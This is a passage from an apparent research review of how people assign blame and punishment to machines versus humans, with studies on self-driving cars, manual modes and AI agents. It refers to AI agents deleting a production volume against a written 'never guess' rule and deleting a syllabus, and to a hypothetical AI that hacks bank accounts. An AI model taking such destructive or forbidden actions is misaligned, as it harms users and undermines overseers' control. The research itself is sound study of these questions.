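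Blame was lower when the crash was unforeseeable and when the driver or car had tried to prevent it. But low capability raised blame by 4.6 points, although the researchers had expected it to lower blame. Perhaps participants thought that an incapable driver should not have been on the road, and so blamed the decision to drive. For a self-driving car, somebody else makes that decision. All three effects were modest. The largest, that of trying to prevent the crash, accounted for only about 3% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained.

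### An agent that succeeds on one run and fails on the next

When an engineer does a job well one day and badly the next, her colleagues may suspect carelessness, because people don't usually lose a skill overnight. The same inference is unsafe for an AI agent, which can act differently on identical inputs. It may check which environment a volume belongs to on one run and skip the check on the next. Small differences in the files it reads can also change whether it makes the check.

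Suppose an investigator reran the PocketOS task a hundred times and the agent deleted the volume in four of the runs. This model, with these tools and instructions, would have a failure rate of about 4%. That rate may be quite stable even though nobody can predict which run will fail. The other 96 runs would show that the model can do the task safely, so "lack of ability" wouldn't describe the failures well. They wouldn't show that the model tried less hard in the four that went wrong. The useful question about control is who knew the rate, or should have measured it, and who decided that an agent with that rate could work where it might reach production data.

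The amount of reasoning an agent does before acting is the closest thing it has to effort. Some developers let customers adjust this with a setting called "effort". A low setting could make an agent more likely to skip a check. But a person chose the setting or accepted the default, so the setting is evidence about what that person controlled.

Reviewers may find it hard to think in terms of failure rates, especially when the task looks easy. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 participants read about crashes that followed a mistake by a human or machine driver. They blamed both kinds of driver more for mistakes in simple situations than in complex ones. This makes sense for human drivers, since a mistake on an easy road suggests inattention, but it makes less sense for machines, which can be unreliable at things people find easy.

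People's expectations of an AI also affect how they judge its failures. In the first of two experiments, Jones-Jang and Park gave 541 American adults a story in which a patient died after brain surgery or the reader lost a lawsuit. The surgeon or jury was either human or an AI. Participants rated the fairness of the AI's decisions at 2.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.72 for the humans'. They thought the AI had less control over the outcome, which made them more lenient, as Weiner's theory predicts, but raised its fairness rating by only 0.03 points. They also thought it had performed less consistently, which lowered the rating by 0.10 points. Most of the gap remains unexplained. Some of it may come from the stories, because the human surgeon was a Harvard-trained veteran and the AI surgeon had no credentials.

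In their second experiment, 599 adults imagined losing a lawsuit or being turned down for a job after experts had put their chance of success at either 97% or 50%. Participants judged a decision by an AI as less fair when the odds had been 97%, but the odds made no such difference to how they judged decisions by humans. Jones-Jang and Park conclude that people expect AI to be perfect and punish it for falling short. However, the percentages described the participants' chance of success, not the AI's reliability. The experiment shows that a surprising rejection seems especially unfair when it comes from an AI, but it didn't test how people would judge an agent they already knew failed on 3% of runs.

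### An override that may be no use

People also look for signs that whoever was supposed to supervise the machine could control it. An obvious sign is a "manual mode", an option that lets a person take control back from the machine. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) tested its effect in four sets of experiments in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*. Dinerstein (2024) describes the designs of these experiments in *The Illusion of Control*.

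In the first experiment, 97 Americans chose between self-driving cars with and without a manual mode. Most wanted the manual mode, even though it cost 10% more and the car drove better by itself.

In the next study, 136 Norwegians read about a fully autonomous car that was safer than human drivers but swerved into traffic and severely hurt two people. Half read that the car had no manual mode. The others read that it had one, but the owner had chosen to let the car drive. Participants used seven-point scales to rate the owner's moral responsibility, how much criticism and punishment the owner deserved, and their own anger. They also rated the liability of the owner and the manufacturer. They condemned the owner more when the car had a manual mode. They considered the manufacturer more liable than the owner, but less so when there was a manual mode.

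Owners of partly autonomous cars showed the same pattern. It also held for stories about a robot surgeon that cut a healthy artery, an AI radiologist that missed a tumour, and an AI investor that lost a widow's savings. Dinerstein reports which way the ratings moved but not how far.

In the last experiment, designed to find the reason, 454 Americans read about an autonomous car that injured a child. They were told that the AI made mistakes either as often as human drivers or less often. The manual mode led participants to see the person as more of a cause of the accident and made it easier to imagine the person preventing it by acting differently. Both judgments were associated with more blame, and participants still gave the person extra blame when the AI made fewer mistakes than human drivers.

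Participants who blamed the owner in the Norwegian story for letting the car drive were probably influenced by hindsight bias. One could defend their judgment on the grounds that the owner chose not to use the manual mode, a choice that owners without one don't have. But the car drove more safely than people do, so letting it drive was the prudent choice.

Arnestad and colleagues write that a manual mode increases blame even when the person has no time or ability to use it. A sudden swerve is plausibly such a case. But the experiments Dinerstein describes compared cars with and without a manual mode, and he mentions none that compared people who had time to react with people who did not. The experiments are good evidence that a manual mode increases blame, but weaker evidence that people ignore whether anyone could have used it, because participants may have assumed that the owner had time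 to grab the wheel.

People can also assign responsibility to someone with no override. In *Not in Control, but Liable?*, Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024) ran seven experiments with 2,668 participants. They compared the owner of a private driverless car, a passenger in a driverless taxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi. None of the three was driving, and each vehicle injured a pedestrian in the same way. Participants still held the occupants of the driverless vehicles more responsible than the ordinary taxi passenger. They did not think these occupants had more control over the driving, but did expect them to have foreseen what might happen if they used a driverless car.

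This result is relevant to users of AI agents, who also hand over a task and then watch or leave. Reviewers may blame a user for trusting the agent even if they accept that she couldn't have prevented the failure once the agent had started. Whether that is fair depends on what she knew about the agent when she gave it the task.

Formally supervising an AI increases the blame a person receives. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants judged the supervisor of a supervised AI as more responsible, more aware of what it was doing and more deserving of punishment than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. That judgment is reasonable if the supervisor was watching the system and could stop it. A supervisor who held the role only on paper is in what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, absorbing blame for a system she barely controls.

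### What the word "autonomous" changes

Descriptions of the machine can also act as cues. *Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2024) used 24 short accounts of accidents, and little changed between versions of each account except the name for the machine. In one, a worker was repairing a conveyor belt at a car plant when a metal rod went through his shoulder. Some participants read that "an autonomous fabrication robot" had been moving the rod, and others read that "a fabrication machine" had. Participants in the first two experiments rated the machine's agency and how much it was to blame on seven-point scales. The third experiment used a single story about an armed military robot that shot a girl during a raid. Participants read that the robot had either more or less sophisticated sensors, navigation and independence from human oversight.

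| Experiment | Participants | Change in the machine's perceived agency | Change in blame on the machine | Change in blame on humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Autonomous robot" instead of "machine" | 145 | +0.27 | +0.29 | +0.03 for the safety manager (not significant) |
| The same, with questions about feelings | 143 | +0.30 | +0.35 | Not measured |
| More sophisticated robot instead of less | 282 | +1.09 | +0.58 | −0.01 for the officer, −0.17 for the operator (neither significant) |

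The label had a small but consistent effect. In the first experiment, about half of the extra blame was linked to the extra agency. Participants thought both robots and machines had almost no feelings, so they weren't blaming the robot more because they thought it could suffer. The extra blame on the robot also didn't relieve the people around it of blame, and participants always blamed the humans substantially more than the robot.

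Dawtry and Callan did not test for the reverse effect, in which people credit a robot with agency because they already blame it. Alicke's idea of blame validation suggests this could have happened in the first two experiments, where participants learned of the accident before rating agency. Blame can't explain the difference in agency ratings in the third experiment, where participants rated the robot before reading about the shooting.

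None of this is clearly distortion. A robot with better sensors had a better chance of recognising a girl, so sophistication is some evidence of control. Even the word "autonomous" is informative, because it implies that the machine selects some of its own actions. But it doesn't show whether the robot could have avoided this accident, and two writers might use different words for the same machine.

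Other experiments have found that a machine's role does affect how people judge the humans working with it. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* (2026) randomly assigned participants to stories with low, moderate or high AI involvement. Ratings of the human's responsibility fell from 5.56 with low involvement to 3.87 with high involvement on a seven-point scale, while ratings of the AI's responsibility rose from 1.99 to 4.76. Participants' sense of control also fell, from 5.07 to 3.32. But the stories also told participants how much authority the human had and how far the human could intervene, so those who held the human less responsible when the human had less power were using relevant evidence.

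By contrast, working with an AI can make a person seem more responsible when nothing indicates who made the mistake. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies about bank employees who processed loans with either an AI or a human colleague. The team did something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants or lending irresponsibly. Participants held the employee more responsible when the colleague was an AI, by between 7 and 14 points out of 100. The standardised effects ranged from small (d = 0.24) to fairly large (d = 0.71). The difference appeared even when participants imagined themselves as the employee, though people usually prefer to blame someone else.

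Nyilasy and colleagues support the explanation that people think an AI has less autonomy than a person, and so treat the human as the one who was free to question or override a decision. Beliefs about the AI's mind did not explain the difference. The four studies were not preregistered (the researchers had not publicly committed to their analyses beforehand), but the result appeared in all of them.

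These findings are compatible with Dawtry and Callan's. Calling a machine autonomous adds blame to the machine but doesn't change a safety manager's duty to prevent accidents. Replacing a human colleague with an AI removes the only other person who might have been at fault. News stories about a "rogue" agent may therefore make the agent seem more blameworthy without reducing the user's blame much, though these experiments did not test that wording.

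### Control cues in an agent's transcript

An agent's transcript contains cues that these experiments did not test. The following assessment is inferred from their results and from how agents work.

When an employee quotes a rule and then breaks it, we can usually infer that she understood the rule and could have followed it. That inference is less safe for an agent, even though the quotation can look like proof that it knew better. How much the quotation shows depends on when the agent wrote it. If the agent quoted the rule before acting, the rule had some effect on what it wrote, but only reruns could show how reliably it follows the rule. If it quoted the rule only afterwards, as in Crane's "confession", the quotation reveals little about the earlier decision.

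The same rule, "never guess", also shows that the user who wrote it tried to prevent a certain kind of mistake. In Stojilović and colleagues' experiment, trying to prevent a crash reduced blame. How much credit the user deserves depends on whether she had reason to think a written instruction would be enough.

An agent's apology is not evidence that it could have prevented the failure. People who apologise often say that they were careless or should have checked, as did the agent that deleted the professor's syllabus, and Weiner's theory associates this explanation with the most anger. Van der Woerdt and Haselager's results suggest that readers will attribute more agency and somewhat more responsibility to such an agent. A reviewer could guard against this by reading the commands before the apology.

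A stated plan is better evidence if the agent wrote it before acting. If an agent writes that it will delete a volume to clear a credential error and then does so, the deletion was probably not a stray command. The plan is evidence of human control only if someone who could understand it saw it in time to respond. A user has almost no control if the plan appears on the screen two seconds before an irreversible command. A reviewer should therefore check when the plan appeared, whether the product displayed it or kept it in a log, and how long the agent waited before acting.

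An approval button is the closest equivalent to manual mode. It is strong evidence that the user had control if it appeared for the command that did the damage, with a message explaining what the command would destroy, and the agent had to wait for the user's answer. It is weaker evidence if the message showed only a string of code, or if the user had already approved two hundred harmless commands that day and had little reason to read the next one closely. If the button never appeared for that kind of command, its existence is not evidence that the user could have stopped the command.

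Sometimes the approval button doesn't appear because the user has switched on automatic approval. In that case she did have control, but she used it earlier, when she turned on the setting. A reviewer should therefore find out whether the product had warned her that the setting covered deletions.

Arnestad and colleagues' findings suggest that reviewers will blame a user more, and the developer or deployer less, whenever a product has an approval button. Experimenters could test this by giving reviewers the same transcript of a deletion with one of three product descriptions, in which the product has no approval button, a button that does not cover deletions, or a button that gives the user a minute to refuse. Only the third version gives the user control over the deletion. If reviewers blamed the user more in the second version than in the first, they would be responding to the mere existence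 of a button.

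## Whether a machine is blamed more than a person for the same mistake

A reviewer who blames a user for ignoring an approval button must also decide how much to blame the agent, and she may judge it differently than she would a person. Experimenters test for this by describing the same failure twice, once with a person and once with a machine, and comparing how people judge each version.

Both the results and the summaries of them conflict. *How AI Reshapes Human Morality*, a review of the field, states that when AI causes harm, people tend to blame it more than they would blame a human. But *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled 12 studies and found that people attributed less responsibility to artificial agents than to humans who performed equally well. The gap was about half a standard deviation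 (g = −0.51).

That average doesn't settle whether machines are blamed more, because it combines blame for bad outcomes with credit for good ones, and people may treat the two differently. In an experiment with 940 participants, covered in Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?*, people gave AI driving assistants more credit for successes than blame for failures. The gap in Zhou's analysis also came mainly from nine studies in which participants imagined interacting with the agent (g = −0.63). In the three studies where they actually interacted with one, the gap was small and not statistically significant (g = −0.19), though three studies could easily be too few to detect a real difference.

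The individual experiments are more informative because each specifies who did what. But their participants judged hypothetical failures, and no experiment tested people who review real agent failures.

### When two drivers share a car

The best-known evidence that people blame machines less than humans comes from stories about cars with two drivers. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked 786 Americans about a car with a main driver and a back-up driver, who was supposed to correct the main driver's mistakes. Each driver could be a human or a machine.

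In one story, the main driver was on a safe course, but the back-up driver swerved and killed a pedestrian, so only the back-up driver made a mistake. In the other story, the main driver was heading for a pedestrian and the back-up driver did nothing, so both made a mistake. Participants rated each driver from 0 to 100 on blame and on how much that driver had caused the death. The researchers combined the two ratings.

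When only the back-up driver was at fault, a machine scored 84 and a human 87, which was not a reliable difference. When both drivers were at fault, the results were:

| Main driver | Back-up driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of back-up driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

People gave a machine driver a blame rating 11 to 15 points lower when its partner was human than when its partner was another machine, although the machine behaved identically in both cases. They gave a human driver about the same rating with either kind of partner. So most of the blame they took off the machine did not shift to the human.

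A second experiment with 779 Americans included cars with only one driver. A lone driver that failed to swerve scored 76, whether it was a human or a machine.

Awad and Levine (2020) published these results along with two further studies (375 and 2,000 participants). People again rated the machine lower than the human when both were at fault, but the gap was smaller. It was about 17 points in each of the first two studies, 11 in the fourth and less than 3 in the fifth, the largest study. The results therefore give good support for the direction of the effect in shared cars, but not for its size.

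In May 2016, a driver died when neither he nor Tesla's Autopilot braked for a truck. Rumours quickly spread that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, but further investigation found no evidence for them. Awad and Levine present the coverage as an example of the public focusing on the human, though one crash isn't enough to establish why people did so.

Both of Awad's stories involve supervision, because the back-up driver's job is to watch the main driver. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, studied cases where a person and a machine acted independently and both contributed to a harm. Across three studies, 628 participants judged cases from driving, medicine and the military. Participants assigned more blame to a party that had broken a norm than to one that had followed it, and in the first two studies this difference was the same for humans and machines. That agrees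 with Awad's result for a single mistake. The third study found that the more participants blamed one party, the less they blamed the other, whether that party was human or machine.

### When the machine acts alone

Awad also found the opposite bias, in work with Franklin and Lagnado. In both experiments reported in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, people blamed a machine more than a human for the same mistake. The experiments had 198 and then 317 participants, who judged crashes caused by a single driver's mistake.

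The second experiment included novel situations, such as having to cross the central line illegally to get past a stationary vehicle. Participants blamed machines more than humans for mistakes in both novel and complex situations, but the difference in simple situations was inconclusive. Machines tend to struggle with novelty and to be good at fast calculation, so a well-informed observer might blame them more than humans in complex situations but less in novel ones.

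Participants again assigned the most blame in simple situations, about 73 out of 100 on average, compared with 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. The kind of situation affected blame far more than the kind of driver did. Simplicity may help explain why people blamed Awad's lone human and lone machine equally, since his pedestrian story was also simple. But it can't be the whole explanation, because people in Franklin's first experiment blamed machines more than humans in simple situations.

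Stojilović and colleagues also found that participants who didn't know the details of the accident blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers. Without those details, people have to rely on what they already believe about machines and drivers.

Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, show how much those beliefs can matter. They gave 206 people in the UK descriptions of six road incidents, each with three endings: a near miss, a minor accident and an accident with injuries. Half the participants read that an autonomous computer system was driving, and the other half read that an experienced person was. In five of the six incidents, people blamed the computer more and trusted it less. In the sixth, which involved a bus, they blamed the person much more.

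A follow-up experiment found that this reversal depended on how easily a human driver could have foreseen the accident. People seem to expect a human driver to anticipate trouble, and they blame the driver more when he doesn't. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people apply stereotypes about what each kind of driver does well, rather than holding machines to a single, higher standard.

Participants read that the computer had an "impeccable safety record". That description makes an accident more surprising, and participants may have blamed the computer more for falling short of it.

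### Accidents and deliberate wrongs

In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo and colleagues (2021) ran dozens of experiments, assigning each of 5,904 people in the United States to judge either human or machine actions. The scenarios included an excavator that accidentally digs up a grave and a tsunami alert that fails to warn a town. People judged machines more harshly than humans for accidents and physical harm, and humans more harshly for unfair treatment.

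Hidalgo built a statistical model to explain the pattern, which he describes in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*. The model predicts how wrong people think an action is from how harmful and how intentional they think it is. In simplified form:

- For a machine, wrongness rises with harm.
- For a human, wrongness rises with harm multiplied by intention.

Suppose people rate the harm at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a man caused it by accident and they rate his intention at 0.1, his score is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. If he did it deliberately and they rate his intention at 0.9, his score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A machine's score depends on the harm rating of 0.8 in both cases. The model therefore predicts that people judge a person much less harshly when the harm was accidental, but judge a machine almost as harshly as if it were deliberate.

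Participants also tended to think that a person had meant the outcome either a great deal or very little, while their ratings of machines' intentions clustered together. This difference explains most of why they condemned humans more for unfairness, but not why they condemned machines more for physical harm.

The model shows which ratings go together but not which came first. Someone who already condemned an action may have rated it as more harmful or more intentional for that reason, as Alicke's idea of blame validation predicts.

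*Moral deficiency in AI decision-making* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also supports the finding on unfairness. It measured people's moral response to discrimination by an AI or a human, and the average response was lower for the AI. For discrimination based on education, it was 4.14 for the AI and 5.05 for the human. For discrimination based on age, it was 4.39 and 5.30.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) contains the scenario most like an agent failure. A user asks an AI to make money, and the AI decides to do so by hacking bank accounts. In another version, the user tells the AI to hack the accounts. Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking. Participants rated blame from 0 to 100.

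| What the hacker was told to do | Blame on an AI hacker | Blame on a human hacker |
|---|---|---|
| Make money | 74 | 94 |
| Make money by hacking bank accounts | 47 | 87 |

People blamed the human more for the same act, especially when the hacker was following orders. But the two columns come from separate experiments with different participants (159 with an average age of 38, and 160 with an average age of 45), so some of the gap could reflect who took part. Participants may also have thought that a person could refuse an order to rob a bank but an AI could not, which would be a sensible reason to blame the person more.

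When the user asked only for money, participants in this research blamed the AI more than its user (74 versus 50), but less than a human who did the same hacking. A headline that people "blame the AI more" could refer to either comparison, but only the one with the human hacker shows whether people hold a machine to a different standard.

Moral dilemmas have produced less consistent results. In the trolley dilemma, someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Malle and Scheutz's *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* found that people blame robots more than humans for doing nothing in such dilemmas. An experiment covered in PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* found that people blamed an AI more than a human for diverting the trolley, but found no such difference in the footbridge version, where saving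 the five means pushing someone to his death. These findings are a poor guide to how people blame an AI agent that deletes a database, because people disagree about which choice in a dilemma is the mistake.

### Anger and lost trust

*Blame games* (2025) reports an experiment in which 250 participants considered a minor or a serious error by a human or an AI. The human's errors drew stronger negative emotions at both levels of severity. This is consistent with the experiments in which people blamed machines more, because blame is a judgment of fault and the emotions were measured separately. A reviewer may feel calm about an agent's mistake and still judge the agent too harshly.

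Trust is different from blame because it concerns what someone expects next time. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described "algorithm aversion", the tendency to avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Awad and colleagues summarise the finding this way: people lose trust in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same error. Awad's team took this as a reason to expect harsher blame for machines, but did not find it in their own experiments.

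More recent evidence on trust is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that people trusted the autonomous car less in the same five incidents where they blamed it more. *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents* reports that people trusted AI advisers less than human advisers and blamed them more. But Zhou and colleagues pooled studies of trust in general and found no significant difference between humans and artificial agents in how much participants relied on them (g = −0.02) or how trustworthy they considered them (g = −0.11). Most people may therefore start with similar trust in both and lose it faster when a machine fails, though Zhou's analysis didn't isolate trust after an error.

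People can reasonably lose trust in a machine faster than in a person. An engineer's mistake is evidence mainly about that engineer, but a flaw in a model may affect every copy of it, so the same failure could soon happen to another customer. Still, one failure is weak evidence of how often the model fails, and a person who abandons a tool after one error may switch to something that fails more often.

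In Franklin's second experiment, people who trusted self-driving cars more tended to blame them more after a crash, perhaps because they felt let down. The link was weak, with trust accounting for less than 3% of the variation in blame.

### Mind perception

Many researchers explain these differences by the kind of mind that people think a machine has. Mind perception is how much agency (the capacity to plan and control its actions) and experience (the capacity to feel) people think something has. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* summarises the usual finding that people see adults as having a lot of both, and machines as having some agency and almost no experience.

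The proposed explanation is that people hold something responsible only if they think it could choose what to do. They should then blame a machine less than a person for the same act if they see little agency in it, and blame it more as they see more agency. The averages from Zhou and colleagues fit this, since people attributed both less agency (g = −0.71) and less responsibility to artificial agents. But the two averages come from different sets of studies, so they can't show that people assign less responsibility because they see less agency.

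Experiments that change a machine's apparent agency are better evidence. When Carro and Lagnado let the AI choose to hack, blame on it rose from 47 to 74. When it also chose the goal, as part of a plan to gain power, blame did not rise further. The increase may not come from mind perception at all, because an AI that chooses to hack has also done something worse than one that obeys.

Carro and Lagnado also cite Joo, who found that people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human less accountable. Nyilasy's research on bank teams found that beliefs about the AI's mind played no such role.

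How much people think an AI can feel may affect their anger more than their blame. In *Blame games*, participants who thought the AI had less capacity to feel than a human had stronger emotional reactions to the human's errors than to the AI's. This difference was smaller among participants who thought the AI had more capacity to feel. Perceived agency made no significant difference to their emotions.

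Mind perception can't account for all the results. People blamed machines more than humans in Franklin's crashes and less in Awad's, though the machines presumably seemed to have no more of a mind in Franklin's. People's beliefs about a machine's mind may set a rough level of blame, but the circumstances of the failure also affect it.

### Which explanations fit the results

The main findings differ in who acted, what kind of failure it was and what participants rated:

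| Research | Failure | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues, first study | Human and machine share a car and both make mistakes | 786 | Machine rated lower: 53 to 57, against 73 to 78 |
| Same study | Only one of them makes a mistake | 786 | No reliable difference |
| Meier and colleagues | Human and machine act independently | 628 in three studies | Blame followed the broken norm |
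| *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* | One driver makes a mistake | 198 and 317 | Machine blamed more |
| Zhang and colleagues | One vehicle in six road incidents | 206 | Machine blamed more in five, less in one |
| Hidalgo and colleagues | Many kinds of accident and wrong | 5,904 in dozens of experiments | Machine judged worse for accidents, human for unfairness |
| Carro and Lagnado | Deliberate hacking | 159 and 160 | Human blamed more |
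| *Blame games* | Minor or serious error | 250 | Human's errors drew stronger negative emotions |

Much of the conflict between these findings disappears when the failures are separated by type. People were harsher on machines mainly when a machine acted alone and caused an accident. They were harsher on humans when the act was a moral wrong such as hacking or discrimination, or when a human and a machine sharing control both made mistakes. The exception is Awad's study, where human and machine drivers acting alone received the same scores. This grouping is an interpretation of separate experiments, and nobody has tested all these features in one experiment.

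Perceived competence doesn't explain why Awad's participants were lenient towards the machine in shared cars. They rated humans and machines as equally competent, whether they answered before or after reading about the accident. Awad's team suggested that people may be unsure what blaming a machine means, but left the question open.

The opposite explanation for the extra blame in Franklin's experiments is that people expect machines to drive better. Franklin's team thought their data ruled this out, because participants said a machine was more likely than a human to make a mistake. But participants answered that question after reading about several crashes, which could have lowered their expectations. The team left open the possibility that people demand more of a machine even when they think it is less capable.

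Zhang's follow-up gives the best-tested explanation because it examined foreseeability directly and explained a reversal. This explanation also fits the Path Model, in which blame for unintended harm depends partly on foresight. Hidalgo's explanation, that intention matters more when people judge humans, covers a wider range of cases but depends on a statistical model.

Some apparent differences in how much people blame humans and machines may come from the wording of the stories participants read. In an experiment by Liu and Du, people blamed the automated system more than the driver for crashes in partly automated cars. Zhang and colleagues point out that the story attributed the system's failure to a "malfunction" and the driver's to "inattentiveness", so participants were comparing two different failures.

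### The likely direction in a given case

The same agent failure can resemble several of these experiments at once, so no single correction would suit every review. The following predictions are inferences from the experiments' results.

In the PocketOS case, how harshly readers judge the agent may depend on where the account starts. If it begins when the agent runs into the credential mismatch, the agent looks like a machine that acted alone and caused an accident, and readers may judge it more harshly than they would an engineer. If it begins when somebody at PocketOS leaves a powerful token in a file, both the company and the agent have made mistakes, and readers may judge the agent less harshly, as Awad's participants did with the machine. This second prediction is less certain because nobody at PocketOS was watching the agent the way a back-up driver watches the road.

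The agent's "confession" could also affect the judgment, because a reader who takes it as an admission that the agent knowingly broke the rules may treat the deletion as a deliberate wrong. She might then blame the agent more than she would for an accident, but less than she would blame an engineer who wrote the same words.

None of this shows which judgment is correct. If people give a machine 57 points and a human 73 for the same mistake, they may be too lenient with the machine, too harsh with the human, or both, and some of the difference may be justified. A reviewer needs a separate standard of care to decide how much blame either one deserves.

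A review team could check its judgment by giving a second reviewer the same record with "contractor" in place of the agent's name. The two reviewers may reasonably propose different remedies, but if reviewers given different versions repeatedly disagreed about the causes, or about what PocketOS could have foreseen, a likely reason would be that one version described a machine and the other a person. The substitution won't always be believable, because a log that shows forty files read and a volume deleted within a minute doesn't look like a contractor's work.

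## Whether people want to punish a machine

Many people say they want machines punished, even though most people think an AI agent feels nothing. If a contractor wipes a company's database, the company can dismiss them, and everyone involved will see that as a penalty. If an AI agent does it, the company can stop using the agent or ask the developer to retrain or delete the model, but the agent loses no income. In a review, a measure that satisfies the wish to punish may do little to prevent the next failure. The evidence that people want machines punished comes from experiments about invented harms and staged encounters, mostly with robots or with medical and military AI. None of them tested reviewers of real agent failures.

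### The retribution gap

In 2016, the philosopher John Danaher argued that autonomous robots will leave people wanting to punish someone when nobody deserves it. He called this the retribution gap. Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, summarises the argument roughly as follows:

1. When people see harm, they look for a culpable wrongdoer and want him to suffer because he deserves it.
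2. As robots become more common and more autonomous, they will cause more harm.
3. People will therefore look for someone to punish for that harm.
4. Neither the robots nor their makers are likely to deserve it. Robots lack the kind of mind that guilt requires, and the makers may have had too little control over what the robots did.
5. People will therefore want retribution and find no proper target.

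The wish for retribution is narrower than Tetlock's social-control goal because it concerns only what the wrongdoer deserves. Danaher worried that people would punish someone who didn't deserve it, or lose trust in courts that refused to punish anyone. After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving test vans and slashed their tyres. Kraaijeveld describes the attacks as apparent retaliation.

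The argument is weakest in its claim that the makers are not to blame. Some philosophers reply that a person who deploys an autonomous system takes on a supervisor's responsibility for it. The claim also fails whenever somebody was seriously careless. In the PocketOS case, people decided what the token could do and how fast the API would delete data, so a reviewer has those decisions to examine before concluding that nobody was at fault.

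Kraaijeveld accepts that people want to punish machines but denies that this justifies doing so. Drawing on the philosopher Wiegman, he argues that anger at wrongdoers probably evolved because punishing them had useful effects, such as deterring others. People would then feel that wrongdoers deserve to suffer even if their suffering had no value apart from those effects, so the feeling is poor evidence that it has such value. Kraaijeveld concludes that people should restrain the impulse, as they can restrain an unwanted bias. He acknowledges that the argument removes only one support for retribution. It also doesn't show that people can restrain themselves after a serious loss.

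Danaher's premise that robots don't deserve punishment is a moral claim, and the public may not share it. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested this with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In their story, a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, and the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. The pilot was either a man or an AI system that made its own decisions.

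Participants held the AI pilot less morally responsible than the human one, but their average rating for the AI was still above the midpoint of the scale. They held the general more responsible when he sent the AI than when he sent the human, though still less responsible than the human pilot. The average rating across pilot and general was about the same in both versions. Kneer and Christen measured responsibility rather than punishment, but *Hiding Behind Machines* offers evidence that people who delegate to machines may escape some punishment too.

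### Wanting punishment without expecting it to work

Gabriel Lima and colleagues asked about punishment directly in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*. They surveyed 3,315 US residents and then repeated the study with a demographically representative sample of 244. Each participant read about a harm in medicine or war. An AI program, a robot or a human had caused it, either under supervision or acting alone. These are the average ratings in the main study, on a scale from 0 to 3:

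| Rating | AI program or robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Punishment deserved | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness of the action | 0.54 | 1.92 |

On average, participants wanted a fair amount of punishment for machines they considered barely aware of what they had done. But they disagreed widely. The standard deviation for punishing a machine was 1.28 on a scale only three points wide, and a substantial number of participants wanted no punishment at all.

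Before reading the story, participants who would judge a machine answered general questions on a five-point scale centred on zero. On average, they doubted that punishing a machine would satisfy the demand for retribution (−0.89) or deter it from future offences (−0.75). They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), which a machine would need to pay compensation, and giving them physical independence (−0.55), without which a criminal sentence is hard to imagine. Lima's team called this conflict the punishment gap in the title of a 2020 paper.

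The averages may overstate the conflict between wanting to punish a machine and doubting that punishment would work, because partly different people held the two views. Participants who expected punishment to deter a machine wanted more of it (r = 0.34), as did those who expected it to serve retribution (r = 0.28). But both correlations are modest, and Lima and colleagues report that most participants wanted some punishment regardless.

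### Whether people mean reform

Participants did agree, on average, that machines could learn from their wrongful actions (+0.55). Lima and colleagues suggest that reform "may be the crucial component" of the wish to punish machines. If people who say "punish it" mean something like "correct it", they aren't contradicting themselves.

The survey gives this suggestion little support. Participants who believed that a machine could reform were no keener to punish it than those who did not (r = −0.02). If reform were the main motive, this belief should have correlated with the wish to punish, as beliefs about deterrence and retribution did. The result doesn't rule the motive out, because someone may think that engineers can correct a machine without punishing it, and Lima's team did not ask participants for their reasons. A better test would be to tell some participants that engineers had already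 corrected the fault. If people mainly wanted reform, most of those told this should no longer ask for punishment.

People may also punish a machine to influence other people. PsyPost's *Groundbreaking psychology research sheds light on the trust dynamics of human machine collectives* (2023) covers an experiment with money in which participants knew that bots had no use for it but acted as if the bots did. Rahwan, one of the researchers, said that people can signal their trustworthiness to other humans by punishing bots that don't cooperate. Lima and colleagues mention that punishing an AI could also teach people that an act is wrong without making a person suffer.

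### Blaming a robot and punishing it

Blame and punishment usually go together, but they don't have to. *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots* (Lee, Ruijten and colleagues, 2021) measured them separately. A small humanoid robot told participants that, in a version of the trolley dilemma, it had once let a runaway train kill four miners instead of diverting it and killing one. The robot reported this flatly to half the participants, while with the others it looked down and said it felt guilty and ashamed.

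In two online studies, 108 Americans and 106 Dutch people watched the robot on video. In the third study, 106 people sat alone with it in a Dutch laboratory while experimenters controlled it from another room.

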